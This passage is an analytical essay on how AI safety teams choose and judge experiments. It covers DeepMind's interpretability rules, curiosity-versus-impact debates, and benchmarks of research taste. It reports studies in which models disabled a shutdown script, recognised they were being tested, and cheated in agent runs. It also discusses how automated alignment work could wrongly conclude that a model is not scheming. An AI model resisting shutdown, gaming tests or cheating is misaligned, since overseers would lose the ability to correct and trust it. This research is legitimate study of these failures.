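Hindsight affects these accounts to different degrees. Askell's team wrote before anyone knew what would follow, so its paper is good evidence of what the team found and planned in 2021. It isn't evidence that prompting was an important step, because people made that judgement later, once the approach had succeeded. Redwood wrote its retrospective after a disappointing result, when any questionable decision can look like a cause. Ziegler called his explanations "informed speculation", and the team never re-ran the project with larger models, more frequent updates or the better version of the task. The team did measure the failure to learn from the adversarial examples, but the claim that a different task would have gone better is an opinion.

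Laboratories also choose what to publish, and they have much more reason to describe the beginnings of a method that worked than a week's experiment that led them to drop an idea. DeepMind's explanation of why it turned away from sparse autoencoders and Redwood's public correction are exceptions. One reader praised Redwood's correction for not insisting on a positive view of the research. None of the three episodes here is a clear false negative, but that doesn't show that false negatives are rare, because they seldom leave a record.

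Anthropic wrote the main accounts of two of the three episodes, and it sells the model studied in one of them. The model's system card includes findings that count against the company, along with reports from two outside groups. One of these groups, Apollo Research, said it could not rule out that it measured low rates of deception partly because the model recognised its tests. But both groups had only a short time with early versions of the model, and Anthropic decided which of its own experiments to describe.

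The hardest evidence to get is how each laboratory's research would have gone if it had started differently. The steering experiment had a control, and Askell's team compared models of many sizes, but these comparisons were within single experiments. If Anthropic had begun with preference models and skipped the prompt, it might have arrived at the same training methods just as quickly, since the idea of rewarding answers that people prefer didn't depend on the prompt. If Redwood had begun with tasks that a computer could check, it might have found the weakness in its classifier within weeks, or it might have got excellent results on an artificial task and published a different false positive.

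## How research teams decide that an experiment is informative

Redwood discovered only after publishing that its first experiment had too many parts that could fail. Teams would like to know such things beforehand, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team published rules for choosing and abandoning experiments in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after it came out, Nanda recalled learning little from sparse autoencoders in the first half of 2024, and more once the team asked what people could do with them.

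### DeepMind's rules

A project starts with what the team calls a North Star, a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from acting differently when they recognise a test. The models that matter most don't exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task on a current one. They try the simplest methods first, usually prompting the model, reading its reasoning, steering the model or training a probe. They develop a new method only if these fail, and then compare it with the simple ones. The reasoning behind this order resembles Steinhardt's rule, since a method that takes an hour to try gives more information per hour than one that takes a month.

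The rules also allow exploration without a proxy task, within limits. Researchers should study something that resembles future systems, such as a released model that misbehaves. The team holds projects on tiny language models or model organisms to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over. It aims to know within two weeks whether a line of research shows promise, and recommends at most one extension, also of fixed length. By then the researchers should have an objective test of what they found. A prediction about how a change will affect the model's behaviour is enough, but it shouldn't rest only on interpretability concepts. Showing that a steering direction makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than showing that a feature's label mentions tests.

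The two-week limit applies to each approach, so a team working on a hard problem can spend two weeks on one approach and the next two on another. The essay accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer. When the available proxy tasks are very poor, it usually recommends waiting for more capable models.

Researchers judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards their ultimate goal. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a poorly designed benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. That score should not convince the team that it has made progress, so it would need a different task.

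This criterion covers only success, and a team that drops projects after two weeks also needs to know what failure means. Suppose the researchers think an approach has a 50% chance of helping with the real goal. An approach that would help has a 20% chance of succeeding on the proxy task within two weeks, and one that wouldn't has a 1% chance. Success raises their confidence from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or 95%. Failure lowers it only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99), or 45%. The task easily meets DeepMind's criterion, but a team that dropped every approach that failed it would lose 80% of the good ones. Researchers could avoid this by also asking, before they start, how much a failure would change their minds.

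### The shutdown case

DeepMind's main example of simple methods in use concerns models that resist being switched off. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, built a test in which a model solves mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The model learns that if it requests the next problem, the computer will shut down. It can prevent this by disabling a script, and some models did so even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. One worrying explanation was self-preservation.

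Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes didn't allow itself to be shut down. White-box methods would have been expensive on such a large model, so the researchers first read its reasoning. The paper reports that Gemini was trying to finish what it took to be its main job, solving the remaining problems, which it couldn't do if it allowed the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They stopped there because the simple methods had worked.

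The result is good evidence that Gemini didn't have a survival drive strong enough to override any instruction. It is weaker evidence that unclear instructions caused the original behavior, because the new prompt made the order both clearer and stronger. A weak tendency to keep itself running, which a firm order could override, could also explain the result.

For another model, Grok 4, the strength of the instruction to allow shutdown mattered far more than its clarity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Grok 4 avoided shutdown 72% of the time when the user's prompt told it to comply. Making clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered the rate only to 67%, but saying that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered it to 2%. With the first instruction alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 avoided shutdown 0% of the time and its o3 model 2%.

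The full study of this test, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It found large differences between models. All of them were less likely to obey the instruction when it came in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. According to a footnote in DeepMind's essay, some versions of OpenAI's Codex still resisted occasionally under the clarified prompt.

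The simple methods were therefore a good first step, but they were not enough to explain shutdown resistance in general. Adding a prompt that was clear but not forceful would have tested the team's explanation more directly. Reading a model's reasoning also shows why it acted only if the written reasoning includes the real causes, and recent models often recognise tests without mentioning it.

### Exploring first

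Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic does similar research in a different order. According to DeepMind's essay, the team picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries whatever seems promising until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

One project he supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot adopts. The researchers worked without a clear goal for a month or two before noticing that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent that character. They could then test whether holding the model at a high value along that direction would protect it from jailbreaks and reduce odd flattery without making it less capable. If they had kept strictly to a limit of two weeks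 and one extension, they might have stopped too early.

DeepMind's essay opens with the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of good practice, but that experiment too started from curiosity. Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey argues that a higher rate of misbehaviour would have been a bad target, because a team searching for directions that raised it could have found ones that caused misbehaviour directly. Aiming only to stop the model from mentioning tests wasn't enough either, because several directions did that without revealing any misbehaviour. The researchers had to explore further to understand how these directions differed from the ones that did reveal it.

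DeepMind attributes this success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new, little-studied models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make. It accepts that Lindsey's team can relax the rules but doubts that most researchers can. That may be right, but it makes the rules hard to test, because people can attribute any success without the rules to the team's unusual talent or access.

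The published evidence for the rules is mostly DeepMind's own experience. In the essay, the team says it drew its lessons from many projects, but it calls several of its examples "stylised" and doesn't compare them with similar projects that ignored the rules. Two of the examples are good evidence for testing a discovery afterwards, but not for choosing the test beforehand, because the researchers found their proxy task only after the discovery. In one, a group using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up came across features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing. The group then showed that steering with these features could make the model invent facts or refuse to answer easy questions.

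There is better evidence that the team follows its own policy. It moved away from sparse autoencoders, in which it had invested heavily, after they performed worse than simpler methods on proxy tasks. It is still unknown whether other teams would do better research under the same rules.

### The case for deeper science

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that planning research around its likely impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Ngo also thought that much of the AI safety field had given up on solving alignment and was instead working on things like alarming demonstrations that mainly help persuade politicians. He considered DeepMind's approach more principled, but worried that it could drift in the same direction.

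Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team thanks for years of advice, replied that nearly all progress comes from modest practical improvements. He thought that work such as monitoring models' reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would. Ngo didn't deny this, but said it would take luck, and he wanted more research that would let people know in advance that a solution works. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

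The interpretability researcher David Bau responded with a historical example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In 1600, Venetian glassmakers were making spectacles, which were extremely useful. In 1609, Galileo built a telescope from Venetian glass and showed the city's senators distant ships, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is.

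A reader objected that Galileo wasn't just idly curious but hoped to contribute to a long debate about the Earth's place in the universe. Bau agreed and revised the post. The telescope couldn't settle that debate quickly, but a few nights of watching Jupiter's moons gave Galileo evidence that not everything circles the Earth. A result like that would probably have passed a two-week check. The example is a better argument against requiring practical uses than against requiring quick evidence. We also remember Galileo because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the curious people who found nothing.

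In its essay, the DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, though team members disagree about how much. The team argues that too many interpretability researchers already work this way because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. This argument depends on how many people do each kind of work, which the team admits it finds hard to judge.

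In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, which matters if future AI systems are very different from today's.

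Gao agrees with DeepMind that a field needs ways to measure progress, but he would measure the explanations themselves. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with the values that their explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so those tests can't show which method is better. Researchers therefore use weaker versions and make them stricter over time.

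As evidence of progress, Gao cites a 2022 study in which researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, components with 64 channels each, to explain one simple behaviour. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind.

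Another objection, made in 2026, is that a metric can improve while understanding doesn't. Suppose a researcher trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. The descriptions might help auditors catch more bad behaviour and still mention reasoning that never took place. A study can also reveal how a model works without beating a simple baseline at anything. Teams that continue only the projects that beat baselines will drop such studies.

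DeepMind's essay partly answers this by treating the two kinds of project differently. Researchers who offer a new method must compare it with simpler ones, while those who offer an explanation need only show that it makes correct predictions that weren't obvious. But the essay also says that most insights into today's models aren't directly useful for safety and are valuable mainly for showing which methods work. That view would give little encouragement to researchers who care about an explanation for its own sake.

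### Measuring the choice of experiments

These disagreements are partly about "research taste", or good judgement in research. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into strategic taste (choosing the right problem) and tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting the results). *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste in AI models and human experts.

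The eight tasks are open-ended problems from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so that programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and last up to 120 hours in total.

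Twenty-four experts, some recently at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford, worked under the same limits. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

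The score used is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finishes a 40-hour attempt with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results often varied greatly between tasks. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing it with the experts on the other seven gave almost the same multiplier. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Only about three of the 24 experts attempted each task, so the baseline is the best of a few attempts.

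The models were efficient at raising scores but less careful about deciding which results were real. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much the score varied by chance alone, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also combined several training runs in one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

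Another part of the study tested whether models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. Accurate predictions save time because there is little reason to run an experiment whose result is already clear. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on the study's scale. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeated runs differ by chance. By late 2026, models had closed half the gap between these two errors.

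None of the 540 model submissions that the study classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing techniques, 20% followed standard recipes and 8% changed a known component. Forecasts of self-improving AI often depend on new ideas, but the lack of them here may not show an important limit of the models, since the tasks may simply have rewarded good combinations.

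### When there is no score

Every attempt in the main experiment had a quick and reliable measure of progress. Alignment researchers usually have to invent their own, and TasteVal includes a small test of that skill. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had access to their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who had to work without them.

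Without a score, both models made their own tests in almost every attempt, which is much like choosing a proxy task. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its prediction of what the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. The researchers could identify the poor tests because they had a real score, but nobody has such a score for whether a future AI will be safe.

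In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure alignment judgement more directly. Claude wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Holding these discussions and keeping only strongly confident judgements raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised agreement to 77% but left just 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

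Agreement with experts is a weaker standard than a measured result, because the experts may share a mistake. In 1970, a test based on the preferences of leading AI researchers might have penalised proposals to train deeper neural networks. TasteVal avoids this problem by scoring real outcomes, but it only covers tasks that a computer can score. A high score on either kind of test is therefore limited evidence that a model could choose good alignment research.

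*rTaste* (2026) tests something closer to choosing a pilot experiment. Models read a recent paper and proposed small experiments. An experiment counted as good if it wasn't obvious and opened a direction worth a larger study. Most of the experiments were sound, but few opened a new direction. They mainly tested the paper itself or extended it in ways many researchers would have suggested. The approach could still be useful for running controls that authors leave out, since each check costs only a few dollars. The study had no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

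Some alignment work comes with scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents reduced known faults such as deception. The study also tested ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted one. The comparison was unequal because the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

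When the study's agents tried to improve scores on three to five different benchmarks for the same fault, their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen. When they used only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. A team that relies on a single proxy task could likewise choose a method that works only on that task. Using several tasks that measure the same goal in different ways offers some protection, although all of them could leave out the same part of the goal.

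### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why success on scored tasks may not carry over to the rest of alignment research. It considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the work and help estimate the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. That estimate could be persuasive and badly wrong even without deliberate sabotage.

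The problem lies in tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment on a model organism implies about a real system, or which research directions deserve more resources. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people don't notice. Some may be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

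Correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion if researchers treat them as more independent than they are. Suppose people start out thinking an AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and amount to one study, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the probability of danger is 33%. Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, because they have the same weights and training.

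The first clear sign of a mistake in alignment might come only after release, so the paper concludes that agents would have to do this kind of work reliably from the start, and that training them on human approval won't be enough.

The argument describes how automated research could fail, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Human researchers also produce convincing errors, as the inventors of many image defences did, and the paper acknowledges that people can still catch many of the mistakes current agents make. For instance, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out any cheating their monitors missed. Chen and colleagues also agree with the institute that research without benchmarks is riskier to automate, and give this as one reason for studying faults that people can already measure.

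The institute proposes experiments that would test agents' judgement more directly. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a finished project too recent to be in its training data, and compare the agent's next steps with what the human team did. The human team's conclusions would serve as the answer key, but they could be wrong. Researchers could also have one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. In that experiment, the researchers would know exactly which errors were there.
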